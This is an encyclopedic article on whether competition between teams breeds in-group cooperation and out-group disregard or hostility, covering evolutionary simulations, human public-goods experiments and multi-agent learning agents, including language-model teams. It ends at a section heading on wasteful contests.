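# Competition between teams as a source of cooperation within teams in learning agents

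## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Parochial altruism is a willingness to make personal sacrifices for one's own group (the in-group), combined with indifference or hostility towards any other group (an out-group). Evolutionary theorists have proposed that humans acquired both traits because prehistoric groups fought each other, and groups whose members made sacrifices for one another tended to win. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since asked whether competition between teams has a similar effect on learning agents, such as programs that play team games or language models that work together on a task. If it does, a team that faces a rival will cooperate more than the same team would on its own. Its members may also ignore what happens to outsiders or try to harm them.

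### Where the claim comes from

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871; second edition 1874) that selection within a tribe should work against self-sacrifice, because a man who would sooner die than betray his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". But he expected selection between tribes to favor it, because a tribe with many members ready to "sacrifice themselves for the common good" would defeat most others. Since tribes had always supplanted other tribes, he thought the moral standard would tend to rise. He gave other causes besides war. He thought people would learn that those who give help usually receive it, and that praise and blame were an even stronger stimulus. Hale, in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (2021), reads him as appealing to both group selection and parental and filial instincts.

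Darwin discussed the other half of the idea, about outsiders, in an earlier chapter of the same book. He wrote that early peoples practised the social virtues almost exclusively towards their own tribe, and that a man who would risk his life for a fellow member would be "wholly indifferent about a stranger". A few pages later he described men who won honour by killing outsiders. Modern statements of the idea often include hostility towards outsiders, not just indifference. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, describe the hypothesis as a joint evolution of "in-group love" and "out-group hate". They credit the name to the economists Choi and Bowles, whose model showed that the hypothesis is logically consistent under certain assumptions about ancestral warfare, and they call the evidence for those assumptions mixed.

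*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) extended the claim from biology to learning agents as a conjecture. It uses the term "adaptive unit" for anything that evolves or learns, from a species to a single trained program. Adaptive units can contain smaller ones, as when communities made up of individuals compete with other communities. The paper proposes that pressure from a rival community tends to resolve conflicts inside a community by aligning its members' incentives. Its example is ant colonies, where the colonies that keep internal peace are more likely to beat their neighbours. The paper's list of open questions includes whether outside pressure does align members' interests and what happens when a member can desert to a more successful team.

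### Social dilemmas

The conflict Darwin saw inside the tribe is a social dilemma, a situation in which each member gains by not contributing although all do better if all contribute. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), a cooperator pays a cost *c* and the partner receives a larger benefit *b*. Two cooperators earn *b* − *c* each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns *b* and the cooperator loses *c*. Defecting saves *c* whatever the partner does, so two self-interested players both defect and earn nothing, when each could have earned *b* − *c*. This is commonly read as a conflict between individual and group rationality (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

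The public goods game extends the dilemma to any number of players. Each player decides how much to put into a common pool, the organiser multiplies the pool by a factor *r*, and all *n* players share the result equally, including those who gave nothing. Contributors get back *r*/*n* of each unit they put in. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes contributing as the expected choice when *r*/*n* is above 1. The dilemma arises when *r*/*n* is below 1 but *r* is above 1.

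The rest of this section uses an example with invented numbers. Four people hold ten tokens each. A token is worth 1 to its owner if kept, and gives each of the four people 0.4 if contributed, so *r* is 1.6. The contributor loses 0.6 on every token, while the other three gain a total of 1.2. Each person ends with 10 if everyone keeps everything, and with 16 if everyone contributes everything. If one person keeps all ten tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, that person ends with 22 and the others with 12 each.

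In experiments with people, players often start out cooperating, but free-riding dominates after several rounds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*. Punishment is one known remedy that doesn't require a rival group. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily even when punishing costs them money and brings them no material benefit, and later work found that the option to punish can keep cooperation stable. An experiment on rivalry therefore has to keep such remedies the same across the groups it compares.

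### Learning from reward, alone and as a team

Most of the artificial agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many trials adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward it can expect, usually counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, describe Q-learning, a well-known method in which the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow from action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

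*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − η) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η [*r* + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the reward just received (no longer the pool's multiplier), *s*′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available to the agent there, η sets the size of the adjustment and δ discounts future rewards. The formula includes only the agent's own payoff. If such an agent plays single rounds of the token game with companions whose behaviour is fixed, its estimate for contributing settles 0.6 per token below its estimate for keeping, so it stops contributing. In repeated play, contributing can earn the agent more overall if its partner returns favours, but the agent is still responding to its own reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at once, so each agent's surroundings change as the others learn.

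A designer can avoid the dilemma by giving every agent a team reward, which is a signal based on the whole team's result. For example, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains up to nine copies of one language model as an organisation, with a chief and the specialists it hires. Everything that any copy writes receives the same credit, computed from the organisation's total reward. In the token game, contributing a token lowers its owner's payoff by 0.6 but raises the team's total by 0.6, so a learner rewarded with the team's total has an incentive to contribute.

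Such a team still has to learn coordination, which means fitting one's actions to those of partners who share the same goal, with no personal sacrifice. This can be hard because all the agents learn from one shared reward, so an agent cannot easily tell which of its actions helped. This is the credit assignment problem. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments for social dilemmas, pairs it with the lazy agent problem, in which an agent benefits from its teammates' work and does none itself. The lazy agent behaves like a free-rider, but only because it has not learned that it would earn more by working.

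Within-team cooperation, by contrast, means acting for the team's benefit at a cost to one's own payoff. The two are easy to confuse because teammates help each other in both, and some games are borderline cases. In the stag hunt that Zarov and colleagues gave their agents, each of eight players chooses either a hare, which always pays four tokens, or a stag, which pays off only if at least six players choose it. Nobody gives anything up when all eight choose the stag, but players may doubt that enough others will choose it. Zarov and colleagues rightly used a public goods game as a separate test, since a group can get better at one and worse at the other.

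In much of the best-known work on rival teams of learning agents, teammates are trained on a shared reward. Du and colleagues cite games in which two teams compete for a fixed stake while the agents within each team collaborate. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) contrasts such contests with the way people often organise themselves, into teams within a larger system that do not compete for a fixed total. Agents trained on a shared reward may become very skilled at guarding a teammate, but this does not show that a rival made them put the team's interest before their own, because their reward never separated the two interests.

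### Four forms of competition

Inter-team competition means any arrangement in which a team's result depends on how it does against another team. These arrangements can have very different effects on the individual member, as the token game illustrates.

In a transfer, the losers pay the winners. Suppose a second group of four plays the same game, and for every token by which one group outcontributes the other, each member of the leading group gains 0.7 and each member of the trailing group loses 0.7. A contributed token now brings its owner 0.4 from the pool and 0.7 from the contest, or 1.1 in total, against 1 for keeping it. Contributing earns 0.1 more whatever anyone else does, so a perfectly selfish player contributes everything. Without the 0.7, contributing a token would again lose its owner 0.6. Contributing is profitable only because each token takes 0.7 from each of the four rivals,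 2.8 in all, and gives it to the contributor's own group.

If both groups respond by contributing everything, the transfers cancel and all eight players end with 16 instead of 10. This gain depends on a productive pool. If a contributed token returns only 0.2 to each member and the transfer rises to 0.9, a player still gets back 1.1 for each token contributed. But when both groups contribute everything, each player ends with 8 instead of 10, so full cooperation within teams leaves everyone poorer, much as in an arms race.

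A prize is a bonus that a third party pays to the group that contributes more. Contributing a token leaves its owner better off only if it raises the group's chance of winning enough to make up for the loss of 0.6. If each winner gets a bonus of 10, the chance has to rise by more than six percentage points. That might happen in a close contest, but when one group is far ahead, a single token changes nothing and its owner faces the original dilemma again. Raising one group's chance of winning lowers the other's, but the other group loses only some of its chance at a bonus, not anything it has already earned.

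Mere comparison has no such link, because the organiser announces which group did better without changing the payoffs. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) used this form, sorting language-model agents into teams and simply declaring the team with the highest total the winner. Contributing a token still lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.6, as it does without a rival. If people give more anyway, the cause must be something outside the payoffs, such as pleasure in winning or loyalty to the group. With language models, it may also be the wording of the instructions.

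In replacement, Darwin's form of group competition, the losing group disappears and copies of the winners take its place. An individual who contributes is still 0.6 worse off, and free riders still do better than contributors in the same group. But a habit that leaves individuals worse off can spread if groups that have it win often enough, because the winning groups are the ones copied. This is multi-level selection, which acts both on individuals within groups and on whole groups. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined it with reinforcement learning, so that agents learned from reward while selection shaped the dispositions they learned with. The rival's loss is essential in replacement too, because it makes room for copies of the winners, but the contributor gains nothing from it. An agent that only follows its own reward,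 with no selection acting on it, would therefore have no reason to change.

### Concern, disregard and hostility

A player who contributes in the transfer game harms the rival group, and it is tempting to call the player hostile. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, offer a formula that keeps the motives apart:

*u* = *x* + α*x*ᵢ + γ*x*ₒ

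The player's satisfaction *u* depends on the player's own payoff *x*, the payoff *x*ᵢ of a representative in-group member and the payoff *x*ₒ of a representative out-group member. A positive α means altruism towards the in-group, zero means selfishness and a negative value means spite. A positive γ means concern for outsiders, zero means out-group disregard, which Böhm and colleagues call neglect, and a negative value means hostility, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to lower theirs. In-group favouritism means only that γ is less than α, so someone with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.2 favours the in-group and still wishes outsiders well. Parochial altruism is a stricter condition that requires α above zero and γ at zero or below.

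In the transfer game, a contributed token adds 0.1 to the player's own payoff and 1.1 to each of three teammates' payoffs, and takes 0.7 from each of four rivals. If the player weights each teammate's payoff by α and each rival's by γ, contributing the token is worth 0.1 + 3.3α − 2.8γ. A selfish player with both weights at zero, a loyal player who ignores the rivals, and a loyal player who hates them all contribute. A player who values all eight people equally also contributes, because the token raises their combined payoff by 0.6. Holding back takes a more unusual combination of weights, such as a little concern for the rivals and none for teammates. Contributions alone therefore reveal very little about attitudes to outsiders. To measure those attitudes, the game must let a player help teammates without affecting rivals, or give up some of its own payoff to harm rivals without benefiting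 teammates.

For a trained agent, α and γ describe how its reward or behaviour weighs other agents' payoffs, and the designer often fixes them in advance. If an agent's reward is the sum of its team's payoffs, α is 1 and γ is 0. In the prisoner's dilemma above, helping a teammate then raises the agent's reward by *b* − *c*, while helping an outsider lowers it by *c*. Cooperation within the team and disregard for outsiders therefore follow from the reward, even without competition between teams. If the reward is instead the team's score minus the opponents' score, γ is −1, and hostility to outsiders also follows from the reward.

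This is why a no-rival control matters. It keeps the game, agents and rewards the same but removes the opposing team. In the transfer game, removing the rival also removes the 0.7 that made contributing worthwhile. An experimenter could replace it by giving each member a bonus of 0.7 for every token the group contributes, without taking anything from anyone else. Contributing a token would again be worth 1.1. If learners contributed as much for this bonus as they did against the rival, the incentive would account for their behaviour.

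## Evolutionary models of group conflict and cooperation

Evolutionary theorists have tried to work out how strong competition between groups must be, when winning groups replace losing ones, to spread habits that put individuals at a disadvantage. They have also asked whether such competition would produce hostility towards outsiders. They rely heavily on computer simulations in which simple artificial individuals inherit a strategy, play games, reproduce and die over thousands of generations. These individuals do not learn during their lives, but selection changes the population much as training changes a learning agent.

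### How much a group must gain

A short calculation shows why competition between groups often fails to produce cooperation. Suppose an individual's expected number of offspring is

*w* = 1 − *cx* + *Bp*

where *x* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else, and *p* is the share of cooperators in the individual's group. Cooperating costs the individual *c*. Everyone gains from having cooperators in the group, partly because the group is then more likely to win contests, and *B* measures that gain. Since *p* is the same for everyone in a group, a cooperator always does worse than a groupmate who does not cooperate. Across the whole population, though, cooperators tend to live among more cooperators than other individuals do. If *F* is the share of the total variation that lies between groups, the average *p* around a cooperator exceeds the average *p* around a non-cooperator by exactly *F*.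 Cooperation therefore spreads only if

*FB* > *c*

Suppose half the groups have 60 percent cooperators and the other half have 40 percent. Even then, *F* is only 0.04, so *B* must be more than 25 times *c* before cooperation can spread. Migration and selection within groups also tend to make groups more alike, which lowers *F* further. This is the main reason many biologists doubt that multi-level selection explains human cooperation. *Evolution of Parochial Altruism by Multilevel Selection* (García and van den Bergh, 2011) nevertheless used it to explain favouring one's own group. Rusch and colleagues cite this paper as one of several examples of the interest the theory aroused.

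Cooperators can also end up with other cooperators without any contest between groups. *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri, 2021) models pairs who play a prisoner's dilemma and can choose differently depending on the partner's group. Some pairs form at random, and others bring together players with the same strategy. In a population where everyone cooperates with everyone, a mutant who cooperates only with its own group does better than the cooperators around it. It receives all the benefits of cooperation when it meets its own kind, and it receives help without giving any when it meets a cooperator from another group at random. Parochialism always wins if players with the same strategy meet often enough. In-group favouritism alone is therefore not a sign that groups once competed.

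### War and the coevolution of altruism and hostility

The best-known model of parochial altruism depends on war. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates foragers under conditions meant to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago. The population has 20 groups, each with 26 members of one generation. Every individual inherits two traits, which combine into four types. Altruists contribute to a pool that benefits the whole group and will risk death for the group, while non-altruists do neither. Parochial individuals are hostile to other groups, and tolerant ones are not.

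| Type | Pays into the group's pool | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Both altruism and parochialism lower an individual's payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a pool that all 26 group members share, and so gets back less than a tenth of the contribution. In peaceful contact, a tolerant individual gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if that whole group is tolerant, while a parochial individual gains nothing. Tolerant individuals therefore gain more from peace with a fully tolerant group than from complete cooperation within their own, which leaves each member only 0.01 better off.

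In Choi and Bowles's model, each group meets another in every generation. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares, so if half of each group is tolerant, three meetings in four are hostile. Hostility cancels the gains from contact but doesn't always lead to war. The chance of war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who do the fighting, because Choi and Bowles assumed that evenly matched groups avoid damaging fights. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. The side with more fighters either wins or draws. If it wins, the other side loses a further fraction of its survivors, equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighter shares.

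If parochial altruists make up 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, a hostile meeting leads to war 30 percent of the time. In a war, defeat kills three-quarters of the losing group's members who survived the fighting, and the winners' children replace the dead in both groups. The members of the refilled groups then play the pool game, couples have children in proportion to their payoffs, and each child has a 25 percent chance of moving to a randomly chosen group.

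Choi and Bowles chose several of these rules to make their hypothesis harder to support. Children inherit altruism and parochialism separately, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist can have children of all four types. Group size is fixed, so a group full of altruists can spread only by conquest. Parochial altruists gain something from the victories they help to win, but the risk of dying far outweighs that gain. An individual who switched to another type would leave more offspring, even though the group would be less likely to win.

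Neither altruism nor parochialism survives alone. Parochial individuals give up the gains from contact, and nobody fights if there are no altruists. Altruists contribute to the pool, but if nobody is parochial, there are no wars in which their numbers could help their group. The two traits can persist together, and the simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15 percent of individuals are altruists, about 15 percent are parochial, most are tolerant non-altruists, and 24 percent of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, both shares are around 85 percent, two-thirds of the population on average are parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile.

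Each state persists because of which groups interact. Peaceful contact happens mostly between groups that both have many tolerant members, so the gains go to tolerant individuals. Wars happen mostly between a group with many parochial altruists and one with fewer, so the gains of victory go mostly to parochial altruists. Chance events in mating, migration, mutation and war occasionally push a population far enough from one state that selection carries it to the other. This shift can take less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most frequent between the two states, when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70 percent of the population. Once nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are too evenly matched to fight often. In the warlike state, 3.6 percent of the population dies in war each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles took from ethnographic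 and archaeological evidence.

In this model, hostile, parochial individuals start the conflicts that make altruism worthwhile for the group, so without them there would be no wars and no group selection. This matters when applying the result to artificial agents, because the designer of a team game sets up the contest, and it takes place whether or not any agent is hostile.

### Objections to the genetic reading

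Choi and Bowles's model is genetic, but they pointed out that nobody had found the genes it assumes. They claimed only that a warlike predisposition, if one exists, could have evolved together with altruism and war. Critics have mostly attacked the assumptions used to fit the model to prehistory. According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now consider the genetic reading implausible.

In the original simulations, larger groups and more migration each reduced both war and the number of parochial altruists. According to the title of a 2021 paper by Dyble, cited by Böhm and colleagues, the evolution of altruism through war is highly sensitive to population structure and to fighter and civilian deaths. How fully the victors repopulate a defeated group's land also matters. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (2011) lets this vary, whereas some earlier models assumed complete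 repopulation.

Another objection is that the behaviour that evolves may not be altruism. Rusch (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, warned that assumptions about how, and how often, groups fight can introduce direct benefits to fighters and high relatedness within groups. A fighter that gains more from victory than it loses by fighting is acting selfishly. A fighter whose groupmates are mostly close relatives may be favouring copies of its own genes, which kin selection explains. Choi and Bowles could answer the first point, because parochial altruists in their model would do better by switching behaviour. To keep relatedness low, they relied on large groups, random mating and migration. But when one group's children settle another's land, many of their new neighbours are kin, so this does not fully solve the problem.

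Choi and Bowles's model also ties together two kinds of sacrifice that may evolve separately, because one trait makes an individual both contribute to the pool and, if parochial, go to war. *Ancestral War and the Evolutionary Origins of "Heroism"* separated the two in a pair of simulations. War strongly favoured a readiness to risk one's life fighting for the group, but only weakly favoured a general altruism that also covered other self-sacrificing help. If the two do evolve separately, rivalry might produce agents that fight hard for their team but still keep their tokens in a public goods game.

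The objections apply less strongly to a cultural reading of parochial altruism. In this reading, as Böhm and colleagues describe it, preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, as people exposed to conflict become more attached to their own group and more hostile to others. Choi and Bowles themselves thought that any conclusion about people today would have to account for cultural learning, because teaching and experience can redirect or override parochialism. The cultural reading also fits the observation by Pisor and Ross, in *Parochial Altruism: What It Is and Why It Varies* (2024), that parochial altruism varies a great deal between individuals, situations and groups. Researchers have tested its predictions on people living through real conflicts, with mixed results.

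### Adding repeated partners

Choi and Bowles's model leaves out any strategy that responds to a partner's past behaviour, even though members of small groups deal with the same partners repeatedly. This gap is important because repeated dealings are the best-known rival explanation for human cooperation. People often help strangers whom they will never meet again. One hypothesis is that human psychology evolved in groups where almost every partner would return, so people still treat a one-off encounter as the start of a relationship. Another is that competition between groups made people cooperative towards their own group. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated the two mechanisms separately and then together.

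Individuals in the model play a game in pairs. Each player starts with an endowment of 1. The first mover can give any part of it to the second mover, and the gift doubles in value. The second mover can then give back any part of its own endowment, and this gift doubles too. If the first mover gives *x* and the second gives *y*, the first ends with 1 − *x* + 2*y* and the second with 1 + 2*x* − *y*. Both end with 2 if they give everything and with 1 if they give nothing. In a single game, the second mover gains nothing by giving back, and a first mover who expects no return does best to give nothing. An individual's strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's most recent gift.

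The population has 40 groups of 24 individuals. In the "repeated interactions" scenario, individuals play only with members of their own group, and groups never compete. In the main simulations, they play up to 100 times with the same partner. In the "group competition" scenario, each individual plays once with an in-group partner and once with a partner from another group, using a separate strategy for each, and paired groups sometimes compete. The "joint" scenario keeps the competition and the out-group game but repeats the in-group game. The competition could represent violence, a struggle over resources or one culture displacing another. As in Choi and Bowles's model, closely matched groups tend not to compete.

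Nobody knows the conditions in which early humans lived, so Efferson and colleagues varied them widely in their simulations. Either 8 or 16 of a group's 24 members migrate each generation, which makes relatedness within groups relatively high or low. The parameter λ (0, 10, 25 or 100) controls how strongly a difference in resources affects the outcome of a contest. The winner is random when λ is 0, and the richer group becomes more likely to win as λ rises. They also varied when migration happens, how much the groups move around, which strategies can arise by mutation and which strategies the population starts with. They simulated 50 populations for each of 936 combinations.

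### Why competition alone usually fails

With competition alone, in-group cooperation evolved only when migration was low (8 of 24 rather than 16), λ was at its highest value of 100, and migration came before the game rather than after it. When any of these conditions was missing, individuals evolved to give little or nothing to both in-group and out-group partners.

Each condition supports a different step between cooperating and winning. Low migration keeps groups different from one another, which is the *F* in the calculation above. A high λ makes the more productive group likely to win. Otherwise, *B* would be small even if the groups differed. The timing of migration matters because individuals carry some of the wealth that cooperation produces, such as skills, health and strength. If they move after the game and before the contest, they take these gains to groups that didn't produce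 them, and the cooperative group enters the contest without its advantage.

Even when all three conditions hold, a group's victory can keep later contests from spreading cooperation. The winning group replaces the loser with a descendant group that is just as cooperative. If groups stay where they are, parent and descendant may face each other next, and since neither has an advantage, their contest does nothing to spread cooperation. Efferson and colleagues controlled how often this happened by moving 0, 20 or 40 of the groups around the map each generation. Similarly, competition does not promote cooperation in trained teams that face only copies of themselves, unless they are rewarded for winning.

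### Why repeated interaction alone fails

Repeated interaction supports cooperation well if the only possible strategies are to always give more than the partner gave, always give less, or give the same amount. Cooperation breaks down when mutation can also produce what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity. A player with this strategy responds to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones, so its relationships settle at an intermediate level of giving.

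An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A lenient cooperator responds to a gift of *x* with 0.8 + 0.2*x*, and a strict cooperator responds with 0.2 + 0.8*x*. Efferson and colleagues call both escalating reciprocators, because they return more than they receive until both sides are giving everything. An ambiguous player responds with 0.3 + 0.4*x*. Two cooperators of either kind, starting with full gifts, earn 2 each per game. Against a strict cooperator, the ambiguous player ends up giving about 0.56 and receiving gifts of 0.65, which double, so it earns only about 1.7. Against a lenient cooperator, it gives about 0.67, receives gifts of 0.93, and earns about 2.2. This is more than the cooperators earn with one another, so the ambiguous player spreads.

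Lenient and strict cooperators behave identically with each other, because both answer a full gift with a full gift. Selection therefore has little effect on their proportions, which drift at random. Eventually the population drifts towards rules that ambiguous players can exploit, and ambiguous players then spread. De-escalating players, who always return less than they receive, do better still and displace them, after which nobody gives much.

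This sequence appeared under a wide range of conditions. Raising the number of games between partners from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference, and cooperation stayed very low when gifts quadrupled instead of doubling. Reducing migration almost to zero helped only a little. Adding mistakes, so that players sometimes gave more or less than they intended, did not restore cooperation, although mistakes do help in some other models of reciprocity. With mistakes, repetition stopped working even in the one case where it had worked, the set of strategies without ambiguous players, at least over long but finite periods. That result depends on players being able to give any amount. Intuitions from the standard prisoner's dilemma, where a player either cooperates or defects fully, don't carry over well to games where gifts can be any size.

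### Why the combination succeeds

In the joint scenario, cooperation often evolved where neither mechanism could support it alone, and it reached levels far above the sum of the two separate effects. This is called super-additive cooperation. It evolved even in populations that began entirely selfish, and it survived high migration, less sensitive contests and migration after the game, though not always when these conditions were combined. The joint scenario did not produce high cooperation under every set of conditions, and contests between winners and their own descendants could still do considerable harm.

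Differences in strategy between groups made up only about 4 to 7 percent of the total variation. By the calculation at the start of this section, a habit that is costly to the individual would then need a group benefit roughly 14 to 25 times that cost. Repeated play lowers the cost. When cooperators respond to one another, they return generosity, so an individual who gives less gains only a modest advantage, or loses out if its partners are strict. Competition between groups then only has to hold off the slow drift towards exploitable rules, by giving an extra advantage to groups that have stayed cooperative, rather than make cooperation advantageous by itself. Efferson and colleagues call this a kind of equilibrium selection, because repeated play makes both a cooperative and an uncooperative outcome possible, and competition tips the population towards the cooperative one.

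Groups ended in stinginess when they played repeatedly without competition, and usually also when they competed without repeated play. A rival therefore had a large effect mainly on groups whose members already had a way to reward one another for cooperating. This unusually specific theory of how rivalry causes cooperation would be compatible with an experiment that finds no effect on strangers in single games, or one that finds a large effect on teammates who meet repeatedly.

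### What evolves towards outsiders

In the joint scenario, the in-group strategies that evolved open with a large gift and escalate, while the out-group strategies open with a small gift and de-escalate. This pair did not evolve regularly in any other scenario. Weak selection explains part of the out-group behaviour, so it is not purely an adaptation for beating rivals. An individual in the joint scenario plays many games with its in-group partner and only one with an outsider, so its out-group choices have little effect on how many offspring it leaves.

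The response to a large gift from an outsider has even less effect, because outsiders evolve to give little and large gifts hardly ever arrive. That part of the strategy therefore drifts to middling values. The resulting rule gives almost nothing in return for a small gift and a middling amount for a large one, which counts as de-escalating but is still more generous than refusing every outsider. Individuals in Efferson and colleagues' game cannot make a sacrifice to hurt an outsider, so hostility of that kind could not have evolved. They show something closer to out-group disregard. In Choi and Bowles's model, by contrast, tolerant individuals gain from contact with outsiders, but no individual can make a sacrifice to help one. Efferson and colleagues point out that most earlier models share this limit, so the kindest way to treat an outsider in those models is to defect.

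### A test in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues also ran their game for money with members of the Ngenika and Perepka, two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, knew of each other and had no memory of fighting each other. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for a casual labourer. The first mover chose a whole number of kina to give, and the second mover stated in advance how much to give back for each of the six possible gifts. The experimenter doubled every gift. Players knew which group their partner came from but not who the partner was, and the experimenters paired people both within and across groups.

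First movers gave much more to partners from their own group. The odds of giving more than any particular amount were about six times as high with an in-group partner (odds ratio 6.3). Second movers returned more when they received more (odds ratio 2.1), and whatever amount they received, they returned more to in-group partners (odds ratio 4.7). They tended to escalate with their own group and de-escalate with the other. This pattern matches the strategies from the scenario that combines both mechanisms, not those from either mechanism alone.

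The match is good evidence of how people behave, but weaker evidence of why. The experiment varied who the partner was, but not whether the groups were competing. The two groups had no history of conflict, so people can't have been responding to a present enemy. Their behaviour might come from an evolved disposition, as Efferson and colleagues suggest, or from ordinary experience. People who have learned that neighbours return favours, and have had no dealings with people 30 kilometres away, might show the same pattern of giving.

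### What a model can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient for a behaviour to evolve under certain conditions. Choi and Bowles did this for parochial altruism, and Efferson and colleagues did it for in-group cooperation combined with weak out-group reciprocity. A simulation can also undermine a claim of sufficiency. In 2024, Efferson and colleagues challenged the assumption that repeated interactions are enough to explain cooperation by showing that a plausible mutation destroys it, at least when players can give any amount.

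No simulation can establish that its mechanism is the one that operated, because different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. For example, in an experiment in Papua New Guinea, people gave more to their own linguistic group and punished outsiders more severely for being ungenerous to its members. Choi and Bowles argued that parochial altruism evolving through war would explain this. Efferson and colleagues, three of whom also ran that experiment, explain later results from Papua New Guinea by competition and repeated interaction together. Bilancini and colleagues' model would predict some favouritism in both cases without any war.

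Choosing between the models requires facts about the past that are hard to obtain. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) calls the idea of constant war among Pleistocene foragers much disputed. Research on chimpanzees, which compete intensely between groups, is also relevant, although *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that shared childcare and the demands of foraging are rival explanations for human cooperation. Efferson and colleagues add that even a reliable count of ancient wars would not settle the matter, because researchers would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

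Someone training teams of agents sets these conditions and doesn't have to reconstruct them. The designer decides whether partners meet again, whether agents move between teams, whether winners face copies of themselves, and whether winning teams replace losing ones. Tonini and Galke have already tested language-model agents under repeated play and rivalry. If a team of agents cooperates more under competition, these models are a reason to check those settings before attributing the increase to the rival.

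## Laboratory experiments on rivalry between human groups

In Efferson and colleagues' experiment in Papua New Guinea, the players came from two real groups, but the game did not make those groups compete. In a laboratory, experimenters can create the rivalry themselves by sorting strangers into groups, giving only some groups an opponent, and comparing how much people contribute. Because chance decides which groups get an opponent, any reliable difference comes either from the opponent or from something introduced with it, such as a change in what a contribution earns. Most of these experiments have found higher contributions when there is a rival, but it is much less clear that the rival itself is responsible.

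### Payoffs that depend on beating the other group

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, had 192 Finnish students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units per round. The experimenter doubled the contributions and split them equally among the group, so a player lost 0.5 units for each unit contributed. Everyone played ten rounds of this game and ten of a competitive version, and half of the sessions began with the competitive one. Groups changed after every round and players stayed anonymous, so nobody could build trust or punish free riders.

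In the competitive version, the computer paired groups at random after each pool had paid out. The poorer group then paid the richer one twice the difference between their totals. This is a transfer, as in the earlier token example, except that contributing doesn't become profitable. A contributed unit raises the group's total by 1, which brings in 2 from the rivals, or 0.5 for each member. That exactly cancels the contributor's loss, so a selfish player is indifferent between contributing and not. Each of the three teammates gains 1, and each of the four rivals loses 0.5.

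Players earned 333 units on average in the competitive version and 251 in the ordinary one. A player earns 200 over ten rounds if nobody contributes and 400 if everyone contributes everything, so these averages correspond to contributions of about two-thirds of their money with a rival and about a quarter without one. Contributions fell from round to round in the ordinary game but stayed nearly level in the competitive one.

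The competition removed the whole personal cost of contributing, so people could have contributed without feeling any differently about their group. When contributing is free, a slight preference for helping teammates or for seeing the other group lose is enough to make people contribute. Puurtinen and Mappes had no condition in which contributing was equally free but there was no rival group, so their experiment can't show how much the rival added beyond the incentive.

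Puurtinen and Mappes also asked the students how they had felt. Students saw their teammates more as collaborators in the competitive game and more as competitors in the ordinary one. On a 100-point scale, anger at free riders was 14 points higher with a rival, and guilt about earning more than teammates was 5 points higher. Puurtinen and Mappes took these answers as a sign of emotions that support cooperation when groups are in conflict. But the change in incentives could also explain some of the anger, because with a rival, each unit that a teammate held back cost each of the others 1 unit instead of 0.5.

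In *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, Cárdenas and Mantilla (2015) found that stronger incentives produced larger contributions. The experiment had 144 players, with six groups in each session. During the last ten rounds, members' earnings were multiplied by a factor that depended on their group's rank, from 0 for the bottom group to 2 for the top. If six groups of four are tied, with everyone contributing 5 of their 10 tokens, each player earns 12.5. A player who contributes a sixth token moves their group into first place alone and earns 23.75. Full contribution is the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Players contributed 7.3 tokens on average and gave more as the rounds went on, but no session reached full contribution.

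### Contests that waste money

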